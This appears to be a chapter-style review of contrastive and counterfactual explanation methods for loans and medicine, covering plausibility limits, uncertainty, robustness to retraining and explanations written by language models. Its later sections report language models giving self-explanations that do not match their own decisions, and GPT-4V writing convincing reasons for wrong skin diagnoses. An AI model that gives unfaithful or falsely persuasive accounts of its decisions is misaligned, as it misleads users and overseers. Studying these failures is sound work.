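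The experiments on KICE tested whether it could balance distance against familiarity on three standard datasets, but not whether patients or borrowers understood the explanations. A familiar feature may also be hard for the reader to change. The method also ignores causal relationships between features. In the diabetes example, running more might cause the weight loss, so the patient may need to do less than the explanation suggests.

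### Written rules and patterns in the data

A method can treat a change as plausible if the result resembles past cases, so experts don't have to write every rule by hand. The simplest version returns a real case, such as Ruth's, so we know that such a person can exist.

A generative model can go beyond the recorded cases. REVISE, one of the methods Altmeyer and colleagues tested, uses a type of autoencoder to search among compressed versions of cases and rebuild the result, instead of changing the features directly. If the network has learned that income and time in the job tend to rise together, the suggested changes will tend to follow that pattern, even if nobody has written it down. But the suggestions also depend on how well the network has learned the data.

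Past cases can't replace limits on what can change, because a feature value that is common in the population may be impossible for an individual to reach. Many approved borrowers have a higher credit score than the applicant, but the applicant can't simply choose a higher one. The data may contain many younger people, so a learned rule could treat losing ten years of age as plausible. Conversely, Ustun and colleagues point out that a change may be open to a person even if nobody in the data has made it, so the lack of an example doesn't prove that the person has no recourse.

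People can read and correct written rules, but the rules leave gaps wherever the experts forgot something. In one of their credit experiments, Ustun and colleagues assumed that every feature except age and number of dependents could change. One set of suggestions for a 28-year-old then included being 60 to 89 days late with a payment once, instead of never. This apparently improved the model's prediction, and no rule excluded it. Someone checking the written rules could quickly add one that does. The same fault is harder to find and fix in a generative model, although one trained on good data might never suggest the late payment.

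For advice, it seems sensible to use both written rules to exclude what a person can't do and past cases to judge which combinations are realistic. Either kind of filter can hide a fault in the model, as happened with the hospital's scan marker.

### Training the model to respect the limits

If a model relies heavily on age, limits on how features can change can keep age out of its explanations, but the applicant may then have to make large changes to the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues' counterfactual training changes the model itself so that its explanations fit these limits more easily.

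Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on past cases. Counterfactual training also generates counterfactuals throughout the process:

1. It picks some of the training cases and chooses a random foil for each.
2. It searches for a counterfactual that respects the limits, changing the case in small steps until the model gives the foil or the search runs out of steps.
3. It compares each successful counterfactual with a real case from the foil's class. Training lowers the model's score for the counterfactual and raises its score for the real case.
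4. It also uses inputs from early in the search, when they have barely changed. Training teaches the model to keep the original output for these.

Step 3 makes implausible shortcuts less effective. As training continues, the counterfactuals should come to resemble real cases, and the two adjustments to the scores should then balance out. Step 4 protects the model against the tiny changes that attackers use to fool image classifiers.

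Protected features need special treatment. Suppose the lender treats age as fixed, and the counterfactual for a 25-year-old is compared with a real borrower of 50. The age difference would make the counterfactual look implausible, although no permitted change could remove it. The method therefore gives the real borrower the counterfactual's age before comparing them. The remaining differences are in features that can change, which pushes the model to rely more on those. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a linear model less sensitive to the protected feature, relative to the others, under certain assumptions about the data, mainly that the features are independent within each class and vary by the same amount in every class.

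They compared the method with ordinary training of the same type of neural network on nine datasets. On average, the counterfactuals were 16% closer to real cases of the foil's class. When some features were protected, the average cost of a counterfactual fell by 18%, but the results varied widely. The table shows the five datasets that weren't artificial. The protected feature was age in the first four. In the fifth, which consists of images of digits, the top and bottom rows of pixels were protected.

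| Dataset | Change in average cost | Searches that reached the foil, ordinary training | Searches that reached the foil, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records (Adult) | −4% (not significant) | 99% | 70% |
| California housing | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card defaults | +18% | 100% | 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 100% | 97% |
| Handwritten digits | +35% | 100% | 100% |

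The housing result is the clearest success. For credit card defaults, counterfactuals required larger changes to the inputs after training and were harder to find. Altmeyer and colleagues think the changes grew because the training removes small, implausible changes, and plausible ones are larger. They also note that a longer search can find more counterfactuals.

The average costs cover only successful searches, which can make the method look better than it is. On one artificial dataset, the average cost fell by 41%, but the share of successful searches also fell, from 56% to 34%. If the failed searches were for the hardest cases, part of the fall in cost came from leaving them out.

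A separate test measured how much the models relied on the protected features. For credit card defaults, the model stopped using age altogether, even though its counterfactuals now required larger changes. On Give Me Some Credit, where the required changes shrank the most, the measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71, and accuracy on ordinary test data fell noticeably. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the data may have violated their assumptions, that other parts of the training may have outweighed the protection, or that their sensitivity measure may not suit this dataset. The smaller changes required on that dataset therefore aren't evidence that the model had learned to ignore age.

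Even when a feature such as age is protected, a model might use a proxy for it, such as the length of a person's credit history. Changing the model also changes its decisions, so the lender would approve some people it used to refuse, and vice versa. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a careless or dishonest owner could shift the model towards features that disadvantaged groups find harder to change, such as education.

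### Getting the knowledge and keeping it current

Experts have to supply much of this knowledge, and what they have to decide depends on its form. Someone has to set a limit for every feature. Ustun and colleagues' costs may also require an expert to judge how hard each feature is to change compared with the others. A causal graph requires a decision about each possible link, and the equations require either more judgment or assumptions that data can't confirm.

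A list of what the reader understands has to come from the reader. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) describes ways to assess prior knowledge, including a questionnaire of true-or-false questions about the concepts in a field. Answering one may be reasonable for a doctor who will use the same system every day, but not for a borrower who wants one explanation. According to the same paper, more prior knowledge doesn't necessarily lead to better explanations, so a longer questionnaire may not be worth the effort.

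Experts may also disagree, and small differences can change the result. With the one-year limits, an officer who thinks the applicant can cut their debt ratio by 10 points will find a way to approval, while a colleague who says 9 will find none. Averaging two opinions can be worse than choosing the more cautious one. If one expert expects pay to rise by 2 thousand a year and another expects no rise, the average of 1 thousand leads to a recommended wait of four years. If pay then stays flat, the applicant's score after four years would be −0.2 and the lender would refuse again. Five years is enough whichever expert is right, but it is 1.7 years longer than necessary if the first one is. The lender could instead give both answers and say what each one assumes.

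Correct knowledge can also go out of date. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's method assumes that the causal rules will not change between the time the program gives the advice and the time the person acts on it. An employer that freezes pay breaks the link behind the 3.3-year wait, even though the lender's model has not changed. Of the two causal methods for uncertain equations, the one that predicts the effect on one individual makes most sense if u covers lasting facts about the person, such as their skills. If u also covers the state of the economy, which may change before the next application, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues think the average effect on similar people may be the better guide.

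The reader's knowledge also changes, partly because of the explanations. Once an applicant learns what a debt ratio is, they no longer need KICE to avoid it, but KICE will keep penalising it until someone updates the list.

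## Building the model's confidence into the explanation

Advice that respects every limit and causal link still tends to end at the decision boundary, because the search stops as soon as the output changes. The refused applicant would need an income of 50 thousand, which gives a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5, where the model is least certain. A probability of 0.8 requires a score of 1.39, or an income of about 78 thousand.

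Whether the extra 28 thousand is useful depends on what the probability measures. Suppose the lender trained the model on records of which past borrowers repaid. The 0.5 then estimates the chance that the applicant would repay, not the chance of getting the loan. The lender approves everyone at 0.5 or above, so an applicant who reaches 50 thousand is certain to get the loan under today's model. A margin above 0.5 is useful if the applicant might fall slightly short, the lender might change the model, or the model's estimate is unreliable for people like the applicant.

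### Probability, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Model confidence is the probability that a model attaches to its output. It is calibrated if outputs given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If only 60% of the borrowers given an 80% probability of repaying do repay, the model is overconfident, and an applicant who aims for 80% gets a smaller margin than a calibrated model would provide.

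Calibration is an average, so it can hide errors about particular groups. Suppose a model gives each of 100 borrowers a 0.8 probability of repaying, and 80 of them repay. The model is calibrated overall, but if 75 of the 90 employees repaid and only five of the ten self-employed people did, its prediction for the self-employed was far too high.

Uncertainty can also have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself. One of two borrowers with identical applications may lose their job, and more records of the same kind won't predict which one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it.

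A single probability doesn't separate the two. One way to do so is to train several models and compare their answers, as Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, do with the trees of a random forest. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for two classes is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0 at a probability of 0 or 1:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average probability.
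- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the models' separate entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

If two models both give an applicant a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average probability and the total uncertainty are still the same, but the aleatoric part is only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits are epistemic, because the models disagree.

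Advice should avoid regions of high epistemic uncertainty, even where the predicted probability is high. The loan formula gives 0.999 to someone with an income of 500 thousand and a debt ratio of 300, although the lender may never have had such a customer. Aleatoric uncertainty matters less for advice, since a lender that approves at 0.5 has chosen to accept borrowers who are as likely to default as to repay. Calibration matters most when the explanation includes a percentage, because people will take the number literally.

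### Explaining the uncertainty itself

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) argues that when a model is very uncertain, its output may depend on accidents of training, such as its random starting values, and an ordinary explanation would reflect those accidents. The paper therefore explains the uncertainty instead of the prediction, by asking what would make the model more certain.

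Their method, CLUE, uses a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many plausible settings of its weights instead of using only one. It also needs an autoencoder to keep the changed input realistic. The search works as follows:

1. The autoencoder compresses the original input, x, into a short code, z.
2. It rebuilds an input, x′, from the code.
3. The network calculates its uncertainty about x′.
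4. The method adjusts z to reduce the uncertainty plus a penalty for the distance between x′ and x.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, for at most 35 rounds, and returns the last x′.

CLUE doesn't have a foil. It can include a penalty for changing the prediction, but Antorán and colleagues set this to zero in their main experiments, so the model may become more certain of either class. This could be unhelpful for the loan applicant. The closest input at which the model is 80% sure has 1.9 fewer years in the job, and the prediction there is that the applicant would not repay. It would take 11.9 more years in the job for the model to be 80% sure that the applicant would repay. CLUE is better suited to a doctor who wants to know which test result is making the model uncertain, or to an engineer deciding what data to collect.

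To test CLUE, Antorán and colleagues trained a generative model on each of five datasets and treated it as the truth, so they could calculate the real uncertainty of any input it produced. The datasets covered law students' grades, reoffending, wine quality, credit and handwritten digits. Each score combined how much uncertainty a method removed with how much it changed the input, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.27 for aleatoric, while a rival that replaces selected features with typical values scored 0.38 and 0.50. Across all datasets and both kinds of uncertainty, CLUE and this rival each had the best score in four of the ten comparisons, so CLUE's advantage was mainly on images.

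The result also depends on the autoencoder. A weak one rebuilds a messy digit as a cleaner one before the search begins, so CLUE highlights differences unrelated to the network's uncertainty. A single search may also miss other sources of uncertainty. *Diverse and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* found that many explanations from an earlier extension of CLUE were nearly identical and proposed a way to generate distinct ones.

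### A guarantee based on past cases

*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the foil and requires the model to be confident of it. It measures confidence with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to turn a model's score into a set of credible outcomes.

Suppose the lender keeps 99 past borrowers out of the training data. For each one, the method calculates how badly the score fits what happened. This misfit is −s if the borrower repaid and s if they didn't, so it is positive when the model was wrong. For a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th smallest misfit, say 0.8. The prediction set for a new applicant then contains every outcome with a misfit of 0.8 or less.

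With an income of 50 thousand, the applicant has a score of 0, so the prediction set contains both outcomes. CONFEX accepts a counterfactual only if its prediction set contains just the desired outcome. This requires a score above 0.8, which the applicant would reach with an income just over 66 thousand. To find the closest input that meets this condition, CONFEX uses a mixed-integer programme much like the one Ustun and colleagues use.

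Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, on average, for new cases that arise in the same way as the past ones, even if the model itself isn't calibrated. But sets with only one outcome may be right less often. If 60 of 100 applicants get sets with both outcomes, those sets can't be wrong. The other 40 could include ten mistakes, and the method would still meet its 90% target even though only 75% of the one-outcome sets were right.

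A search makes this worse because it looks for the closest input that passes, which may be far from any past borrower, instead of picking cases at random. CONFEX therefore divides the past cases into small neighbourhoods, using a tree that keeps splitting until no feature varies by more than a chosen width within a neighbourhood. Each neighbourhood has its own cutoff, and the method rejects any input too far from the middle of its neighbourhood.

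The guarantee now applies within each neighbourhood, but only on average over the people there. Bilkhoo and colleagues note that, unless the inputs are discrete, an exact guarantee for every possible input requires further assumptions. The guarantee also applies to people who already have the new features. Someone who reaches 66 thousand by taking a second job may not repay as reliably as someone who has earned that much for years.

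Checking the coverage requires known outcomes, so Bilkhoo and colleagues replaced each generated counterfactual with the closest real test case that passed the same requirement. They then counted how often the set contained the true outcome. The table shows the results for California housing data with a 90% target. The widths are fractions of the median distance between cases, and the distances are those of the generated counterfactuals for the neural network.

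| Neighbourhood width | Coverage, neural network | Coverage, random forest | Distance, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbourhoods | 71% | 53% | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 69% | 57% | 0.07 |
| 0.15 | 84% | 82% | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 94% | 95% | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0.21 |

Ordinary conformal prediction missed its target by a large margin, as did the local version when its neighbourhoods were too wide. These are averages of only two runs, but the pattern is the same for both models. Without a confidence requirement, the closest counterfactual was at a distance of 0.02, and the safest setting made the change about ten times as large. It also raised plausibility from 0.38 to 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1. On German credit data, the distance rose from 1.69 to 2.58 and plausibility from 0.50 to 1.00.

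Making the settings even stricter can worsen the results. With a 99% target and the narrowest neighbourhoods, CONFEX found no counterfactuals for the random forest on the housing data. For the neural network it found some, but their plausibility was −1.00. Bilkhoo and colleagues suspect that the method had settled on outliers.

### Choosing the type of explanation

Zhu and colleagues use the two kinds of uncertainty to decide what the user sees. If epistemic uncertainty is high, their method withholds the explanation and reports that the model lacks data on such cases. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it gives a counterfactual, and if both are low, it gives a feature attribution.

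They reason that aleatoric uncertainty is usually high where many cases of different classes lie close together. A case with the other outcome is then nearby, but attributions are unstable because a small change to the input can alter the output. Their counterfactual is the closest training case from another class, which for the loan applicant would be someone like Ruth.

They tested this on ten standard datasets. As expected, counterfactuals were closer when aleatoric uncertainty was higher. The correlations between uncertainty and distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89 when they estimated uncertainty from each case's nearest neighbours. This estimate partly guarantees the result, because a case whose neighbours belong to different classes must have a neighbour from another class. The random forest's entropy doesn't have this problem, and its correlations were weaker, ranging from −0.69 to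 0.30, and were positive on two datasets.

SHAP's attributions were mostly less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high. With the nearest-neighbour measure, removing the 30% of cases with the most epistemic uncertainty often made this pattern clearer. On wine data, for example, the correlation between uncertainty and instability rose from −0.31 to 0.52. With the random forest measure, the same filtering lowered the correlation on breast cancer data from 0.36 to 0.07.

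Withholding explanations of cases unlike the training data seems sensible. In one example, the method's counterfactual for an unrecognisable digit was another digit, which explained nothing. The choice between a counterfactual and an attribution is harder to defend. An applicant refused a loan with 99% confidence may still want to know what would have changed the decision, and a list of contributions doesn't show that. Zhu and colleagues tested the stability and closeness of the explanations but didn't ask users which type they needed.

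### A distribution over possible changes

The methods so far return one changed input or a few. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, instead assigns a probability to every possible change:

p(x′) ∝ exp(−η · loss(f(x′), y′) − d(x, x′))

The loss, the distance and the weight η have the same roles as in Wachter and colleagues' formula, where the weight was λ. A change gets a high probability if it is small and brings the model's output close to the desired one. The exponential function always increases, so the most probable x′ is the one that minimises η · loss + d. Kinjo's distribution therefore peaks at Wachter and colleagues' smallest change.

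Other choices use the rest of the distribution. One is the average of all the changes, weighted by probability, but this can fail when there are separate ways to succeed. If a bank refuses a loan of 20 thousand but would grant either 10 thousand without security or 30 thousand with it, the two successful requests average to 20 thousand, the amount it has just refused. A cautious alternative adds random errors to each candidate, averages the loss over the worst 10% of results, and picks the candidate with the lowest average.

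Kinjo compared these choices on Japanese search data from Google Trends. The models predicted monthly interest in the manga *One Piece* from searches for related terms in the previous month. The explanations changed those earlier searches until the prediction reached a high target. The table shows averages over 110 months for a model with two search terms.

| Choice | Size of change | Squared error from target | Still close to target after random errors |
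|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 19.1 | 29.4 | 51% |
| Most probable | 19.3 | 1.0 | 49% |
| Cautious | 29.3 | 1.5 | 76% |

The cautious choice required changes about 50% larger than the most probable choice did. With ten search terms, the changes were about 65% larger, and the share still close to the target rose from 46% to 76%. The search for changes didn't keep the values within Google's scale of 0 to 100, so some of the suggested changes may have been impossible.

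With one model, the spread of this distribution shows how many ways there are to reach the target, so it would remain even if the model were perfect. To include uncertainty about the model, Kinjo mixes the distributions from the three best models. On the two-term data, this lowered the share of sampled changes that met the target from 100% to 83%. The mixture gives weight to any change that works for at least one model, so a sampled change may not work for all of them. The method also can't yet handle yes-or-no features or features that must stay fixed, which makes it hard to use for loans.

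### When the lender changes the model

Another source of uncertainty is that the lender may retrain the model before the applicant reapplies. Suppose the applicant spends two years raising their income to 50 thousand, and in the meantime retraining moves the constant from −0.5 to −0.8. The applicant's score is now −0.3, so the lender refuses them again, and they would need an income of 56 thousand to be approved.

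The main solution is to give advice that works for many possible future models. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, write it as

minimise d(x, x′) subject to P(M′(x′) = approved) ≥ p

where M′ is a model picked at random from a set of possible replacements. If the new constant could be anything from −0.8 to −0.2 with equal probability, an income of 50 thousand has a 50% chance of being enough. A 90% chance requires 54.8 thousand, and certainty requires 56.

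The difficulty is choosing which replacement models to include. Some methods include every model whose parameters are close to the current model's. Ganesh and colleagues show that this set can contain poor models that no lender would use, which makes the advice more demanding than necessary. They prefer the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that fit the data almost as well as the current one. *ElliCE* (2026) approximates this set with an ellipsoid, which makes the search for robust advice much easier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys other approaches, which guard against changes in the data itself or let each model parameter vary within a range.

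Ganesh and colleagues measured the downsides of robustness with three methods, including ElliCE, in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. They split each dataset in half, trained a model on one half and generated advice from it. They trained 100 possible replacements on the other half, kept the good ones, and checked how much of the advice still worked.

More robust advice generally required larger changes. It also directed people towards regions where most past cases had good outcomes, which tend to reflect how the majority behaves. The gap between demographic groups in how hard the advice was to follow grew as robustness increased, especially after adjusting for how often the model refused each group. Some methods kept making the advice harder to follow after reaching their highest achievable success rate. Both halves came from the same dataset, so the tests don't cover a recession or any other event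 that changes who repays.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that the lender should share the burden. A lender that retrains its model could train several equally good ones and use the one that honours the most advice. If each has an independent chance p of approving the applicant, the chance that at least one of k models does is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the applicant with an income of 50 thousand, p is 0.5, so three models raise the chance to 87.5% and ten raise it to 99.9%. The formula covers only one person, but the lender has to use the same model for everyone. In the experiments, choosing the best of ten models increased the share of advice that still worked, and choosing from 100 increased it further, but some advice still failed. The benefit is also limited to the lender that gave the advice, while an applicant with an income of 56 thousand has a better chance at other banks too.

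### What to tell the applicant

A range can convey this uncertainty without statistics. The lender could say that 50 thousand is enough under the current model and that 56 thousand would still be enough after the largest change it expects. Applicants who know that the advice might go out of date can plan better and decide whether the extra 6 thousand is worth the effort.

A confidence figure is riskier because it can be misread. "50%" next to an income of 50 thousand looks like an even chance of getting the loan, although it refers to repayment. The lender would have to state which event the figure describes and check that the figure is calibrated for that event. A model calibrated on repayments does not estimate how likely the lender is to change its rules.

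If epistemic uncertainty is too high for a useful explanation, the lender can say so, but that doesn't help the applicant much. The uncertainty is probably also too high for the model to decide the case, so a loan officer should take over. The officer could then use CLUE to see which entries to check.

There is little evidence on how people understand information about a model's confidence. A radiology trial varied the AI's stated confidence, but most work on uncertainty in counterfactuals has no user tests. Antorán and colleagues, however, ran a user test with 40 graduate students in machine learning. Each question showed one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, and the students predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The certain case came from one of four sources, with ten students assigned to each.

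| Source of the certain case | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| Chosen by another person as similar | 62% |
| Chosen at random | 62% |
| A linear approximation of the uncertainty | 53% |

CLUE's lead is large, and the result for the linear approximation suggests that a poor explanation of uncertainty can be worse than a random example. The reported p-values are extremely small, but Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that each student's 18 answers may not be independent. The students predicted when the model would be uncertain but didn't have to decide whether to trust it, and they knew far more about machine learning than most borrowers do.

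Zhu and colleagues warn that people may reject an explanation that seems uncertain. They also cite a 2022 study by Jiang, Kahai and Yang as evidence that users' own uncertainty affects how well they understand explanations.

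## Explanations written by language models

The methods described so far return changes to numbers, and someone still has to turn these into sentences that a borrower or patient can read. A large language model can write the sentences. It is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Language models enter contrastive explanation in three ways:

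- A language model makes a decision and also explains it.
- A language model makes a decision, and a separate method explains it.
- Another kind of model makes the decision, and a language model puts the explanation into words.

### Asking a language model to explain its own decision

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application as a paragraph and answers "approve" or "refuse". The applicant could ask what would have to be different for an approval. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual. Unlike Wachter and colleagues' method, a language model can write a reply without searching for the decision boundary. The reply is easy to check, though, by entering the changed application in a new conversation.

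Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this check on seven language models and measured how far each suggested change was from the smallest one that would have worked. Nobody can try every possible text to find that smallest change, so they described each case by two to four features with fixed lists of values and ran each model on every combination. In one task, the model predicted from age and education whether an American earned more than $50,000, which gave 80 × 24 = 1,920 possible people. The other tasks covered 1,600 possible houses and 1,936 possible heart patients.

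They scored the suggested changes in three ways:

- Validity is again the share of suggestions that produce the foil, here in a new conversation.
- Excess distance is the distance to the suggested case minus the distance to the nearest case that would have worked. It covers only valid suggestions.
- Exact match is the share of suggestions that are as close as possible while still working.

They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by the feature's full range and averaging the results. Suppose the lender's form accepts incomes up to 100 thousand, up to 40 years in a job and debt ratios up to 100, and that the language model decides exactly as the formula did. The applicant's nearest approval is still five more years in the job, at a distance of 0.04. The explanation "You would need an income of 100 thousand, 40 years in the job and no debt" is valid, but its excess distance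 is 0.64. "You would need one more year in the job" describes a smaller change but is invalid, because the lender would refuse again.

The models made both kinds of mistake, depending on the instruction. The table includes separate figures for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

| | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Average validity, income task | 97% | 36% |
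| Average exact match, all tasks | 3% | 15% |
| Validity, o3 | 100% | About 40% |
| Excess distance, o3 (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When o3 had to change a house so that its predicted price exceeded $1.5 million, it suggested the largest house on the list 46% of the time. The owner learns little from this except that large houses are expensive. Small changes are worse for anyone who acts on them, because most don't produce the intended prediction.

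Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the invalid suggestions. The models' decisions did not appear too erratic to have a clear boundary, since 91.4% of one model's invalid suggestions stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of its task. The models also appeared able to calculate distances, since o3 picked the closest of four cases in all 1,000 trials. The remaining explanation was that the models did not predict their own decisions. In 30 samples of written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances correctly but often treated the boundary as belonging to some other model. Instructions to predict its own decisions at each step raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

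*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on a wider range of tasks. Validity ranged from 42% to 99% on film reviews but only from 0% to 13% on school mathematics problems, where the model had to rewrite a problem so that the model's own answer to it would be a given number. In one example, the target was 25, but the correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22 and the model answered 26.

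Those figures come from new conversations. When the researchers kept the earlier exchange in the model's context, the validity of one model's mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%. The problems were the same, so the model had apparently picked up the target from the conversation. A borrower who checks an explanation with a follow-up question in the same chat could therefore be falsely reassured.

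Larger models may give better counterfactual explanations. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models gave valid counterfactuals more often, but in their main results the larger model of a pair did so in 12 of 18 comparisons. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a stronger pattern in ten models from two families, where each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of suggestions that changed the model's output. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence.

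These results don't contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance. Kalyvas and colleagues used film reviews and pairs of sentences, where nobody can identify the smallest change that would work. Replacing "terrible" with "great" reverses almost any classifier's label for a review, so a model can succeed through a general understanding of reviews, without drawing on any information about how it makes its own decisions. A harder test would use a model with an unusual decision rule, such as reliance on the scan marker, and check whether its explanation mentioned that rule.

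Prompts can also make an explanation look better than it is. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked, but changed the output less often.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that a model's explanation of one answer helps a predictor guess the model's answers to similar questions. The similar questions come from real datasets and differ from the original in only a few features. An explanation can help with these predictions without locating the boundary. For example, "I refused because the debt ratio is high" would help someone guess the decisions on other applicants, even if it didn't tell this applicant how much debt to pay off. The counterfactual tests all used models from before 2026, so current models may do better.

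### Explaining a language model from outside

A separate method can explain a language model without asking it for reasons. Yin and Neubig's *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) treats each next word as a classification, with the word the model chose as the fact and another candidate as the foil. To find out how much an earlier word matters, the method compares its effects on the two candidates:

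[s(fact) − s(fact without the word)] − [s(foil) − s(foil without the word)]

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and its scores s for the candidates are as follows.

| Word removed | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Effect on "are" alone | Effect on the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | – | – |
| keys | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| cabinet | 1 | −2 | 5 | −1 |

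After "The keys to the cabinet", an attribution for "are" alone would put "cabinet" first, because a verb can't follow "The keys to the". Subtracting the attribution for "is" cancels most of this effect, because "is" also depends on "cabinet". "Keys" explains the contrast because it is plural, and "cabinet" slightly favours "is". A variant avoids deleting words by using gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change to each word's internal representation. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied the same subtraction to classes.

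Many questions are about a whole response, and no single pair of words captures them. Luss and colleagues' *CELL your Model* (2024) looks for a small edit to the prompt that changes the response:

1. It removes part of the prompt and uses a second model, T5-large, to fill the gap with different words.
2. It runs the language model on the edited prompt.
3. It measures how much the new response differs from the original, for example whether it contradicts it.
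4. It repeats this with other edits until one changes the response enough.

The explanation is the edited prompt together with its response. Unlike a self-generated counterfactual, it is supported by at least one run of the model. Each attempted edit requires a complete new response, so the experiments counted calls to the model as well as measuring the size of the edits and how often they worked. They used 500 prompts about moral questions and 500 documents to summarise, and compared the method with asking another language model directly for an edited prompt. The method depends on the measure of difference in step 3, since two responses can share few words and still mean the same thing.

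Other methods use language models to write the changed texts. *LIBERTy* (2026) warns that these texts can look better in tests than they are. They did well on an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, because people wrote its reference texts, and both people and language models make the smallest edit that changes a given concept. LIBERTy's reference texts come from a causal model, so changing one concept also changes whatever depends on it, as extra years in the job raised the applicant's income in the earlier example. Explanations based on texts written by language models failed when compared with these reference texts.

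### Putting another model's explanation into words

A language model has an easier job when a separate method has already found the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues used one in this way to word their comparisons of exercises. For the loan, the lender could give the language model this record:

- Fact: refuse.
- Foil: approve.
- Difference: seven years in the job instead of two.
- Unchanged: an income of 30 thousand and a debt ratio of 40.

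The reasons are already fixed when the language model chooses the words. A program can then reject any text that contains a feature or number missing from the record. It can also extract the suggested change and run it through the lender's model, which would catch the error if the language model wrote "five years" by confusing the total with the increase.

These checks would miss some mistakes. The explanation "Stay in your job for five more years and you will be approved" uses only the recorded change, but it presents a fact about today's model as a promise. An explanation can also omit part of a change that involves several features, unless the program checks for every part.

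Domain knowledge that the language model adds is harder to catch. For example, the language model might write that five more years would help "because long service shows that your income is steady". This may be true of borrowers in general, but the formula just adds 0.2 for each year and has no term for steadiness. The sentence passes the check because it contains no new feature or number.

The risk is greater when the prediction model relies on something absurd. For the hospital's pneumonia model, the recorded difference would be the marker in the corner of the scan. A language model might add that staff use portable machines for patients too ill to move, and that such patients often have pneumonia. That could well be true, but it would make a fault sound like medical reasoning. Background facts would be safer in a separate paragraph, taken from a source that experts have checked, with a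 statement that the prediction model did not use them.

### The skin diagnosis study

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested a much looser arrangement on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department. An image classifier made each diagnosis. The participants were randomly assigned to see one of four things:

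- the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence, with no explanation
- a heat map of the image regions that contributed to the diagnosis
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V a classifier's diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote reasons for it even when the diagnosis was wrong. They don't describe giving GPT-4V a foil or a computed set of differences, so its reasons were not tied to what made the classifier choose one diagnosis over another.

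Each layperson judged whether 12 moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. With the classifier's help, people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the 83.3% they would have got by accepting all its diagnoses. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| What laypeople saw | All images | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
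|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the classifier whether it was right or wrong. These explanations had the best overall result because the classifier was usually right. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would do worse than the diagnosis alone once the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a melanoma is far more serious than worrying about a harmless mole, and most of the improvement was in recognising harmless moles.

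The difference between written explanations and the diagnosis alone is less certain than it looks in the table. Each person saw only two wrong diagnoses, and the test of whether written explanations made people more sensitive to the classifier's mistakes was only just significant (p = 0.035).

Laypeople could not easily tell a bad explanation from a good one. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the diagnosis was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was more noticeable among explanations the dermatologists had rated low. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

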